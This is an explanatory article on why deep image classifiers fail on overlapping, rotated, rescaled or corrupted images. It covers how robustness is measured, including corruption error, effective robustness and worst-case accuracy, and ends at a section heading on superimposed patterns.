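# How overlap, rotation, scaling and image corruption cause deep image classifiers to fail

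## What does it mean for an image to be out of distribution?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "7". A deep classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. Such networks make few mistakes on pictures that resemble the training pictures, but they can make many on others. Gu (2023), in *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, names three kinds of input that can produce unexpected results once a network is in use: overlapping patterns, affine transformations (shifts, rotations, changes of scale and shears) and natural corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Researchers call such inputs "out of distribution", or OOD, though the term is imprecise.

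Most of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### From pixels to probabilities

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. In a convolutional network, the dominant design of the 2010s, the basic operation is convolution. A small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the picture. At each stop the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. In Gu's notation, a picture X and a kernel k give the output

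H(i, j) = Σ_c Σ_p Σ_q X(c, i+p−1, j+q−1) · k(c, p, q)

where c runs over the colour channels and p and q over the rows and columns of the kernel. The grid of outputs is a feature map. A kernel with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right, for example, produces large outputs wherever the picture goes from dark to light. Because the same weights apply at every position, moving a pattern one pixel to the right moves its trace in the feature map one place to the right as well, at least away from the borders.

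That correspondence depends on the kernel stopping at every pixel, and it often doesn't. The distance between stops is called the stride. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out that a stride of two is equivalent to computing every output and keeping every other one in each direction. With input width i, kernel width k, a border of p zeros on each side and stride s, the output width is ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1. For example, a 3×3 kernel on a 5×5 image with a one-pixel border gives 25 outputs at stride one and 9 at stride two.

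Pooling shrinks the feature map further. A window slides over the map and outputs one number at each position, usually the largest value or the average. According to Dumoulin and Visin, pooling makes a network invariant to small shifts. With max pooling, the output stays the same if the strongest response moves within its window, but changes if that response crosses into the next window.

The network stacks many such layers, with a simple non-linear step in between (commonly, replacing negative numbers with zero). The last layers turn the final features into one score per class, the logits z. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

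p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, and the class with the highest logit gets the highest probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. For an image that fits none of the classes, softmax still divides all the probability among them, because it has no output for "none of these".

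Training adjusts the weights to make −log p_y small on average, where y is an image's correct label and the average is taken only over the training images.

Many newer classifiers replace convolution with the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced. It cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that without the position vectors, shuffling the patches would not change the map from picture to features. In each layer, self-attention replaces every patch's vector with a weighted average over all the patches, using weights that the network computes from the patches themselves. One extra vector, the class token, collects information from the rest, and the final layer converts it into logits. Gu stresses that a transformer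 can combine distant parts of a picture from the start, whereas the early layers of a convolutional network combine only neighbouring pixels. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) describes the transformer as now a general-purpose design, competitive in recognising, segmenting and generating images. Both designs end with the same softmax.

### What a test score promises

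Researchers test whether a classifier has learned anything beyond its training images by measuring its accuracy on images held back from training. They usually split one collection at random, so that the training and test images come independently from the same source. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, call this a strong assumption, but say that without some such assumption there is no reason to expect the predictions to carry over to new images at all.

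A small piece of bookkeeping makes the point. Write P for the source of the training images and Q for some other source. Then

error on Q = error on P + (error on Q − error on P)

and a held-out test estimates only the first term on the right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the bracket as an extra cost, on top of the ordinary uncertainty that comes from having finitely many examples. Nothing in the training procedure limits its size. Zhang and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the pictures stay exactly as they were but every "cat" is now correctly labelled "dog" and the reverse. A classifier with no error on P would then be wrong every time on Q.

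A common problem is that several different rules can all pass the held-out test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, always placing the stars at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could solve the task by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. All three rules succeed on held-out pictures with the same layout, so the test can't distinguish them. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between position and class, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been relying on position. They note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, so the wrong rules a network can learn depend partly on its design.

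In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) give evidence that networks can rely on cues such as background colour even when the proper cue is easy to use. They divided the MNIST digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and represented each digit so that a linear classifier could separate the classes perfectly. Then they added one more number, a stand-in for background colour, which agreed with the class more often than not in training and always disagreed with it at test time. Although the classifier did not need this number, its test accuracy fell steadily as the agreement in training grew stronger. This experiment used a linear classifier, but the same researchers also demonstrated the effect in deep networks.

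### Covariate shift, and a different problem with the same name

The situation of interest here is called covariate shift. If X is an image and Y is its label, then P(X), how often different images appear, changes between training and use, while P(Y|X), the label a given image should have, stays the same. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

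Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) stays fixed, which means that the correct labels for a given image don't change. The network's own estimate of P(Y|X) may still be poor for images unlike those in training. A textbook remedy is to retrain with each training image weighted by the ratio P_new(x)/P_train(x), so that images typical of the new source count for more. But Zhang and colleagues point out that this method requires every kind of new image to have had some chance of appearing in training. Where P_train(x) is zero, the weight is infinite. If every training photograph was taken in clear weather and the new ones show dense fog, the correct labels haven't changed, but reweighting the training set won't add any foggy images to it.

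"OOD generalisation" and "OOD detection" are different problems. OOD generalisation means giving the right label to an altered picture of a class the network was trained on. OOD detection usually means identifying pictures that belong to no known class. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines it by a change in the labels, where the test classes do not overlap the training classes. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) give the example of a frog shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. Neither label is correct, so the best response is to refuse to classify the picture. A classifier that refused a blurred cat, however, would fail to give a correct label that was available.

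Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, observes that in "out-of-distribution generalization" the word "distribution" refers to the images, while in "out-of-distribution detection" it refers mainly to the labels. He renames the detection task "unknown class rejection", which seems right. The two tasks can also conflict, since a network that tolerates large changes in appearance may be more likely to give an unknown object a known label.

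### Three kinds of change

With x for the original picture and x′ for the altered one, each kind of change has a short formula.

Overlap needs two pictures, x₁ and x₂. The simplest version adds them pixel by pixel, with values above the maximum brightness cut off:

x′ = x₁ + x₂

A blend takes a weighted average, with a between 0 and 1:

x′ = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

A mask m, which is 1 where the first picture should show and 0 elsewhere, lets one picture cover the other:

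x′ = m·x₁ + (1 − m)·x₂

Summing or blending two patterns superimposes them, so they share pixels and both remain at least partly visible. A mask occludes a pattern by removing the pixels it covers.

An affine transformation moves the contents of the picture around without otherwise changing them. For a position u in the new picture,

x′(u) = x(A⁻¹(u − t))

Here t is the shift and A is a 2×2 matrix that encodes rotation, scaling and shear. The formula uses the inverse because the computer looks up, for each position in the new picture, where in the old one the content came from. If the picture doubles in size with no shift, the new pixel at (10, 6) copies the old one at (5, 3). But the new pixel at (5, 3) needs the old value at (2.5, 1.5), where there is no pixel, so the software estimates it from the neighbours. In practice, rotating or rescaling a picture therefore also blurs it slightly.

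A corruption is a function that degrades the picture with a chosen strength s, the severity:

x′ = c_s(x)

The notation follows Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who applied 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet pictures at five severities each in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They define corruption robustness as the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over images x and corruptions c, where f is the classifier and y the correct label. Studies of adversarial examples instead measure the worst case, in which an attacker computes a tiny change to defeat one particular network.

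The three categories are not strictly separate. Gu classes corruptions as additive changes and affine transformations as non-additive. This fits random noise well enough but fits blur poorly, because the amount blur adds to each pixel depends on the surrounding pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich's list of corruptions even includes an elastic distortion that stretches small regions of the image.

A larger difference is that the assumption of an unchanged P(Y|X) is usually safe for affine transformations and corruptions but not for superimposed patterns. A rotated cat is still a cat, and so is a cat in fog, although a 6 turned upside down is a 9 and a severe enough corruption leaves nothing to recognise. When a 3 is drawn over an 8, both "3" and "8" are correct labels, whereas every training image had only one. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the most common mistake in this area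 is naming a type of shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable. Calling overlap a covariate shift would be an example. Because softmax outputs sum to one, the classifier also cannot assign both digits a probability above one half, however clearly both are visible. The experimenter has to decide whether an answer of "3" alone counts as an error.

### Where the distribution ends

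So far "out of distribution" has meant "from a source unlike the training source", but Spratling argues that it is unclear which sources those are. In his view, any image that was not in the training set is strictly out of distribution for the classifier, and any line drawn beyond that is arbitrary. He takes this point from Guérin and colleagues, who cite a geometrical result showing that, with data as high-dimensional as images, even ordinary test images are almost never weighted averages of the training images.

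Guérin and colleagues also show the difficulty in practice. They brightened CIFAR-10 test images by increasing factors and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

Being out of distribution and being misclassified are separate properties, and each occurs without the other. The network misclassifies about 6% of the unaltered images. At factor 2 its accuracy is about 13 points lower, but it still classifies four in five images correctly, and at factor 4 it classifies more than a third correctly. Accuracy therefore doesn't show at which row the images leave the distribution.

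Spratling also objects that distance from the training data is a poor guide to how hard an image is to classify. Two photographs of one object from different angles may share almost no pixel values and yet be easy to assign to the same class, while an adversarial image may be almost identical to a training image and still be misclassified. He says the task depends on whether the image shows a known object, however far its pixels are from any training example.

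The distance between the original and altered pixel values doesn't reliably predict which of two different kinds of change will do more damage. If a rotation and added noise alter the pixel values by equal amounts, we shouldn't expect them to reduce accuracy equally. Distance is a better predictor within a single kind of change. In the brightness experiment, accuracy falls at every step, and this regularity makes a severity scale useful.

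Guérin and colleagues consider defining a set of images as out of distribution when the classifier's accuracy on it drops below a chosen threshold. This definition removes the ambiguity, but it also means that being out of distribution can no longer explain why a classifier has low accuracy on those images, because low accuracy is what the term means.

The term is still useful in a relative sense, if both the training set and the alteration are named. A digit rotated by 40 degrees is out of distribution for a network trained on upright digits and in distribution for one trained on digits at every angle. Modas (2022) cautions in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that training on rotations of up to 10 degrees may not be enough for a rotation of 40 degrees. A blurred photograph is not obviously out of distribution for a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures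 from the web, since many of them are presumably blurred. The change and its strength also need to be named because no model can generalise to test data that bears no resemblance at all to its training data (*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2024).

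## How is robustness measured?

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that accuracy on altered images is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because it depends partly on how accurate the classifier was to begin with. In their example, one classifier labels 80% of unaltered images and 75% of altered images correctly, while another labels 90% and 76% correctly. The second is slightly more accurate on the altered images, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

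The simplest correction is the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images. Here the drops are 5 and 14 percentage points. The relative drop divides each of these by the clean accuracy, giving 5/80 = 6.3% and 14/90 = 15.6%. Both measures favour the first classifier here, but they can rank classifiers differently. A classifier that falls from 90% to 72% loses more points than one that falls from 60% to 45% (18 against 15), but a smaller share of its original accuracy (20% against 25%).

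Both measures also make bad classifiers look better than they are. A program that guesses at random among ten classes is right about 10% of the time on any set of images, so its accuracy drop is zero. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, a 2021 paper on an alternative to the standard convolutional design, acknowledges that it is hard to tell which of two models is more robust when their clean accuracies differ.

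One solution is to compare models with the same clean accuracy. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) tested a capsule network, which represents each digit by a group of numbers rather than a single score. They stopped its training early, at 99.23% clean accuracy, to match a convolutional network at 99.22%. On slightly rotated, sheared and rescaled digits, the capsule network scored 79% and the convolutional network 66%. Matching clean accuracy made the comparison fair, but it required deliberately under-training one network, which nobody can do with a large collection of finished models.

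### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted one number for a classifier's performance across many corruptions, some much harder than others. They divide its errors by those of a reference network, AlexNet, an early deep convolutional classifier. For a corruption c at severities s = 1 to 5, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ_s E(s, c) / Σ_s E_ref(s, c)

where E is the classifier's error rate and E_ref is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the corruption types. A second version first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

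relative CE(c) = Σ_s [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ_s [E_ref(s, c) − E_ref(clean)]

The following error rates are invented.

| | Clean error | Error at severities 1 to 5 | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40% | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Model A | 20% | 30, 35, 45, 55, 65% | 65.7% | 86.7% |
| Model B | 30% | 36, 42, 50, 58, 64% | 71.4% | 66.7% |

Model A's errors add up to 230 and AlexNet's to 350, so Model A's corruption error is 230/350 = 65.7%. For the relative version, we subtract each model's clean error five times, once per severity, which gives 130/150 = 86.7%.

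Model A has the lower corruption error, but Model B has the lower relative corruption error. Model A makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images in total, largely because it makes fewer mistakes on all images, but corruption adds fewer new mistakes to Model B. Model A is therefore probably the better choice for use in fog, while the relative figure is the one to use when testing whether a new design resists fog any better.

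The two measures can also rank real networks differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. AlexNet scores 100% on both, so ResNet-50 is much better on mCE but slightly worse on relative mCE.

### The reference network, the severities and the unreadable image

The choice of reference can change which model scores best, because dividing by the reference's errors gives more weight to the corruptions on which the reference does well. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, which is true if the aim is only to put scores on a common scale.

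When a robustness score divides a model's error rate on each corruption by a reference model's error rate and averages the results, the choice of reference can change which model ranks higher. For example, one model might err on 40% of noisy images and 60% of blurred ones, and a second on 60% and 42%. With a reference that is always wrong, the first model scores 50% and the second 51%, so the first ranks higher because lower scores are better. With a reference that errs on 80% of noisy images and 60% of blurred ones, the first scores (50% + 100%)/2 = 75% and the second (75% + 70%)/2 = 72.5%, so the second ranks higher.

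Relative corruption error is even more sensitive to the choice of reference model. If the reference model loses almost no accuracy under some corruption, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can become very large. If the reference model is always wrong, even on clean images, the denominator is exactly zero and the ratio is undefined. Relative corruption error therefore doesn't work with every reference model.

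Adding up the errors at the five severities also discards information. A model with errors of 15, 20, 30, 75 and 90% has the same total as Model A, 230, and so the same corruption error. But it makes half as many mistakes as Model A in light fog and is wrong 90% of the time in the heaviest fog, so the better choice depends on the weather. Averaging over corruption types has the same weakness, since it counts frost on the lens as heavily as a change in brightness, even if frost is rare where the camera is used. The survey *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also quotes an argument that benchmarks of this kind underestimate robustness in many applications, though not all.

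Error rates also include mistakes on images that nobody could label. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruption severities as running from "negligible to pulverizing". Suppose the strongest corruption destroys all trace of the object in 30% of images. With 1,000 classes, even a perfect classifier would err on about 30% of images, because guessing hardly helps. If a model has 50% error, only about 20 percentage points are avoidable, but the usual score counts all 50. The relative corruption error doesn't correct for this, because it subtracts only errors on clean images.

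Researchers can check how much information about the label remains in a distorted image. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built a test from six highly artificial distortions and set the strongest level so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance. They then fine-tuned a large transformer on images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on pictures rebuilt as mosaics, which means that much of the missing accuracy was recoverable.

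Li and colleagues treat the higher figures as an upper bound on what a model without such training could be expected to reach. I would read them as a lower bound on how many images still contain enough information to identify the object. For the stickered pictures, that is at least 67.4%. The remaining third may be impossible to identify, or may only be too hard for this particular network. Li and colleagues also suspect that the retrained network used cues that people would not, so a "recoverable" object isn't necessarily recognisable to a person.

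### Correcting for clean accuracy

Subtracting the clean error assumes that a good classifier and a poor one should lose the same number of points. Taori and colleagues replace this assumption with a measured trend. They plot many ordinary models, with clean accuracy on one axis and accuracy on the shifted images on the other, and fit a line. Effective robustness is the height of a model above that line:

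ρ = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

where β is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Because accuracies cannot go below 0 or above 1, they fit the line after a logit transformation, which replaces an accuracy p by log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds.

If the fitted line halves the odds of a correct answer, the first of the two classifiers described at the start, with a clean accuracy of 80% (odds of 4 to 1), has a predicted accuracy of 66.7% (2 to 1). The second, with a clean accuracy of 90% (9 to 1), has a predicted accuracy of 81.8% (4.5 to 1). The first classifier's effective robustness is therefore 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points, and the second's is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

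Effective robustness can be positive even when a change makes a model less accurate on both clean and shifted images. Suppose a new training method lowers a model's clean accuracy from 80% to 70% and its shifted accuracy from 66.7% to 60%. The line predicts 53.8% shifted accuracy for a model with 70% clean accuracy, so effective robustness rises from zero to +6.2 points. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy after the change minus the shifted accuracy before it. Here it is −6.7 points. They say a useful method should score above zero on both measures.

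The measure also means very little unless the models' results fall close to a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with thousands of models, using a closely related transformation. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models (R² = 0.996) for a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and 99.0% for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog. But the pattern did not hold for CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, or for a set of tissue slides from different hospitals, where models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on a new one.

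Even a line that fits well depends on which models were used to fit it. On one collection of wildlife photographs, Miller and colleagues found that networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife photographs. The same model could therefore have positive effective robustness relative to one line and negative effective robustness relative to the other.

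### Does the answer stay the same?

All the measures so far compare a prediction with the correct label. Another approach is to ask whether the prediction changes when the picture barely does. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences of images in which, for example, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different labels. With m sequences of n frames each,

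FP = (number of label changes between neighbouring frames) / (m(n − 1))

Suppose a classifier labels five frames of one cat as cat, cat, dog, cat, cat, and labels all five frames of a second cat as dog. The label changes in two of the four steps between frames in the first sequence and in none of the four in the second, so the flip probability is 2/8 = 25%. Both changes come from the sequence that the classifier labeled mostly correctly. A classifier that labeled every picture "dog" would have a flip probability of zero, which is a perfect score.

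In noise sequences, each frame has fresh noise and the frames have no natural order, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every frame with the clean first one instead. On the first sequence, this rule counts one change in four comparisons rather than two. They then divide the proportion of changes by AlexNet's, as with corruption error, and call the result the flip rate.

Stability and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Hendrycks and Dietterich added batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features, to a 19-layer network. This made it more accurate on corrupted images but less stable across these sequences.

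In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) use a simpler test that compares an image with one altered copy. They shift or resize randomly chosen images by one pixel and record how often the top label changes. The result is the chance that an arbitrary tiny change alters the label, because they don't search for a shift that will fool the network.

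A label can change because two classes were nearly tied, which seems harmless. Azulay and Weiss therefore also report the mean absolute change in the probability of the class that originally ranked first. For example, if this probability goes from 0.51 to 0.49, from 0.90 to 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.78 and from 0.70 to 0.10 for four images, and the label changes for the first and the last, then the probability of a change is 2/4 = 50% and the mean absolute change is (0.02 + 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.60)/4 = 0.235. The first image accounts for half of the label changes but adds little to the mean absolute change. The second image, whose probability fell by a third without changing the label, counts only in the mean absolute change.

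A network's measured sensitivity to a one-pixel shift depends heavily on how the experimenter makes the shift, so two correct measurements of the same network can differ. For one version of ResNet-50, moving the cropping window by one pixel changed the label 6% of the time. When the photograph was instead shrunk and placed on a black background, moving it by one pixel changed the label 20% of the time.

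### Average case and worst case

For larger shifts and rotations, the experimenter has to choose between measuring average accuracy over all versions of the images and worst-case accuracy, the share of images the classifier labels correctly in every version. For example, if four images are each rotated by five different angles and the classifier is right on 5, 4, 4 and 3 of the five versions, its average accuracy is 16/20 = 80%, but its worst-case accuracy is 1/4 = 25%.

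Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used a grid of 775 transformations that combined 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 rotation angles of up to 30 degrees. A standard network for MNIST digits correctly classified 94% of randomly transformed digits, but it classified only 26% of digits correctly under all 775 transformations. The 94% is closer to the accuracy a user would see when transformations occur by chance, and the 26% is closer to the accuracy against an attacker who can try every transformation.

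Worst-case accuracy can only fall as the grid gets finer. If a classifier had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on each of 775 versions of an image, its average accuracy would be 99.9% and its worst-case accuracy about 46%. Real failures are correlated, since a network that fails at 12 degrees will often fail at 13. The follow-up study *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) used a grid of 7,500 transformations in some of its experiments and found only slightly lower accuracy than on its coarser grid. This suggests that grids of the usual size come close to the true worst case.

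A weak search is a more serious problem because it misses failures. For a standard ImageNet network, Engstrom and colleagues compared the full grid with two searches that need less computation. Following the gradient of the network's loss, the standard method for finding adversarial examples, gave an apparent worst-case accuracy of 63%. Taking the worst of ten random transformations gave 48%, and the full grid gave 31%. A published worst-case accuracy is therefore an upper limit, since a more thorough search could lower it.

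The worst-case measure also treats an image that fails at one grid point the same as one that fails at 700. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images failed under only a few transformations, but a substantial minority failed under at least a fifth of them.

Probabilistic robustness keeps this information. For an image x with label y, it is the probability that the classifier f still gives the right label after a random perturbation δ:

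PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y)

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, reports the average of the images' robustness values and the share of images whose value is at least 1 − ρ. Here ρ is the tolerated failure rate, which is unrelated to the ρ of effective robustness. If four images have values of 1.00, 1.00, 0.96 and 0.60, the average is 0.89. Three of them pass with a tolerance of 5%, and two pass with a tolerance of 1%.

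A classifier can withstand nearly all random perturbations and still fail in the worst case. *PRBench* reports that a normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an average probabilistic robustness of 97.6% under small uniform pixel noise. The strongest attack with the same limit on pixel changes reduced its accuracy to 0%, so a harmful perturbation existed for every image.

The 97.6% figure applies only to that noise. It fell to 76.2% when the researchers raised the noise limit from 0.03 to 0.08, and to 61.9% with Gaussian noise at the higher setting.

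*PRBench* also computes these averages only over images that the network labels correctly before any noise is added, on the grounds that resisting noise while keeping a wrong answer isn't useful robustness. That's fair, but it removes clean accuracy from the score, which makes a large difference here. A second network, trained on adversarial examples, had higher probabilistic robustness than the normal one (99.6% against 97.6%) but lower clean accuracy (83.8% against 94.9%). Multiplying each network's two figures gives the share of all trials in which it was right at first and stayed right. This is about 83.5% for the adversarially trained network and 92.6% for the normal one, so counting all images reverses the ranking.

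### Do two observers fail on the same images?

Two classifiers with equal accuracy may fail on quite different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to measure this, mainly for comparing networks with people. They record only whether each answer is right or wrong, and count the two observers as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Accurate observers will often agree by luck, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

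κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent observers with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 would both be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so their expected agreement is 0.62. If two real observers with these accuracies agree on 0.75 of the images, κ = (0.75 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.34. κ is 0 when observers agree as often as independent observers would, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same images.

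A high κ doesn't prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compare this to two sorting algorithms that produce the same output through different steps. κ also counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ, such as when a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a truck.

A low κ is not conclusive either, because unequal accuracies limit how high it can be. In the example, the observers can both be right on at most 0.7 of the images and both wrong on at most 0.2, so κ cannot exceed 0.28/0.38 = 0.74. With accuracies of 0.95 and 0.55 the maximum is only 0.12, so a network can look less like a person simply because it makes fewer mistakes. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) points out that κ is always zero if exactly one observer is perfect, and undefined if both are.

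The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, so the true value behind a reported 0.34 could easily be 0.25 or 0.43. When they reanalysed an earlier comparison of 52 networks with human observers, people still agreed with one another more than networks agreed with people, but each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, with accuracies near 75% and no higher than 90%.

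### When an image has two correct labels

Every measure above assumes that each image has one correct label. When two patterns overlap, the score depends on whether the experimenter requires both labels or accepts either. Suppose a classifier names two digits for each of 100 overlapping pairs, and gets both right in 60 images, exactly one right in 35 and neither in 5. Its accuracy is 60% if both labels are required and 95% if one is enough. Counting digits rather than images gives 155 correct out of 200, or 77.5%.

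Chance levels differ just as much. Guessing two different digits at random gets both right in 1 case out of 45 (about 2%) and at least one right in 17 out of 45 (about 38%), so an "either" score of 50% is much less impressive than a "both" score of 50%.

Sabour and colleagues take the two most active digit groups in their capsule network as its answer, and in their examples an image counts as an error if either digit is wrong. *Efficient-CapsNet* (2021), which describes a smaller capsule network, also uses the two most active groups. Requiring both digits to be right is the stricter rule, but always taking two groups makes the task somewhat easier, because the network doesn't have to determine how many digits there are. It would output two digits even for an image of a single 3.

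When two patterns overlap, counting either label as correct suits an ordinary softmax classifier, which gives only one answer, but the classifier can then ignore the fainter pattern completely and still score 100%. If one network must name both digits and another only one, their accuracies measure performance on different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which network handles overlap better.

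## What does a classifier report when two patterns are superimposed?

A classifier that recognises two patterns separately can give most of its probability to a third pattern that isn't in the image when it is shown the sum of the two. This can happen even in a linear classifier with seven input pixels and three classes. Suppose pattern A lights up pixels 1, 2, 3 and 7, pattern B lights up pixels 4, 5, 6 and 7, and pattern C lights up pixels 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. The score for each class is the total brightness of the pixels in its pattern.

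| Image | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| A + B | 5 | 5 | 6 |

When each pattern is shown alone, the correct class has the highest score. When A and B are superimposed, the scores for A, B and C are 5, 5 and 6, which softmax converts to about 21%, 21% and 58%, so the classifier reports C, which isn't in the picture.

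Because the classifier is linear, its scores for A + B are its scores for A plus its scores for B. Class A gets 4 points from its own pattern and 1 from the other, for a total of 5. Class C gets 3 from each, so it wins with 6, although it is only the runner-up for each pattern separately. This interference occurs because each pattern raises the scores of the classes that resemble it, so a class that resembles both patterns gains points from both.

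Both patterns light up pixel 7, so its brightness in the sum is 2. Capping it at the usual maximum of 1 lowers all three scores by one point and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Blending the patterns instead of adding them does change the probabilities. An even blend gives scores of 2.5, 2.5 and 3, and C gets about 45%. C has the highest score only if each pattern contributes more than a third of the blend. Otherwise the classifier reports only the stronger pattern.

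### Explaining away

Instead of comparing the image with each pattern separately, we can ask which mixture of patterns would produce it:

x = aA + bB + cC

Only A contains pixel 1, which has brightness 1, so a = 1. Only B contains pixel 6, so b = 1. Pixel 2 belongs to A and C, so a + c = 1, which gives c = 0. The remaining pixels are consistent with this solution, which correctly identifies A and B as the patterns present.

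This reasoning is called explaining away. A and B already account for all the brightness of pixels 2 to 5, which would otherwise be good evidence for C. The original classifier could not take this into account because it counted each pixel in full for every class that contains it. If the software clips pixel 7 at 1, no mixture fits exactly, but the least-squares fit still has a and b at about 0.71 and c at only 0.14.

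Explaining away doesn't always require solving equations for each new image. *A Flexible Online Classifier using Supervised Generative Reconstruction During Recognition* (Achler, 2012) describes how to compute fixed weights that have the same effect, using a matrix operation called the pseudoinverse. In the seven-pixel example, the new weights for C are 2/7 on pixels 2 to 5, −3/7 on pixels 1 and 6, and −1/7 on pixel 7. Pixels 1 and 6 now count as evidence against C because C cannot produce them. The score of C for A + B is 8/7 − 6/7 − 2/7 = 0.

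The old and new weights both classify A, B and C correctly when each appears alone. Testing on single patterns therefore can't show whether a classifier will handle the sum, and training on them doesn't directly favor the better weights.

### The superposition catastrophe

A network's internal features may not contain enough information to recover both patterns, even when the image does, as in the seven-pixel example. Suppose that a layer has four units, which respond to "circle", "bar", "left" and "right". A circle on the left and a bar on the right together activate all four units. A circle on the right and a bar on the left also activate all four, so later layers cannot distinguish the two scenes.

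This is the superposition catastrophe, a term associated with the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg, who wrote about the problem in 1986. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the ambiguous blend that often results when a network activates several non-selective codes at once. A code is selective if each of its units responds to one whole thing, such as "circle on the left", rather than to a property that many things share. With four such units, the two scenes above would activate different pairs and remain distinguishable, but the network would need a separate unit for every combination of properties.

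Bowers and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, to represent several words at once over the same set of units. It developed units that each responded to a single letter or word, and more of them when it had to represent more words at once. Deriu, Stadelmann and von der Malsburg (2024) propose a different code, in which groups of cooperating neurons represent an object. The network assembles these groups from overlapping fragments that it learns from regularities in its input.

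### Networks that have seen only single patterns

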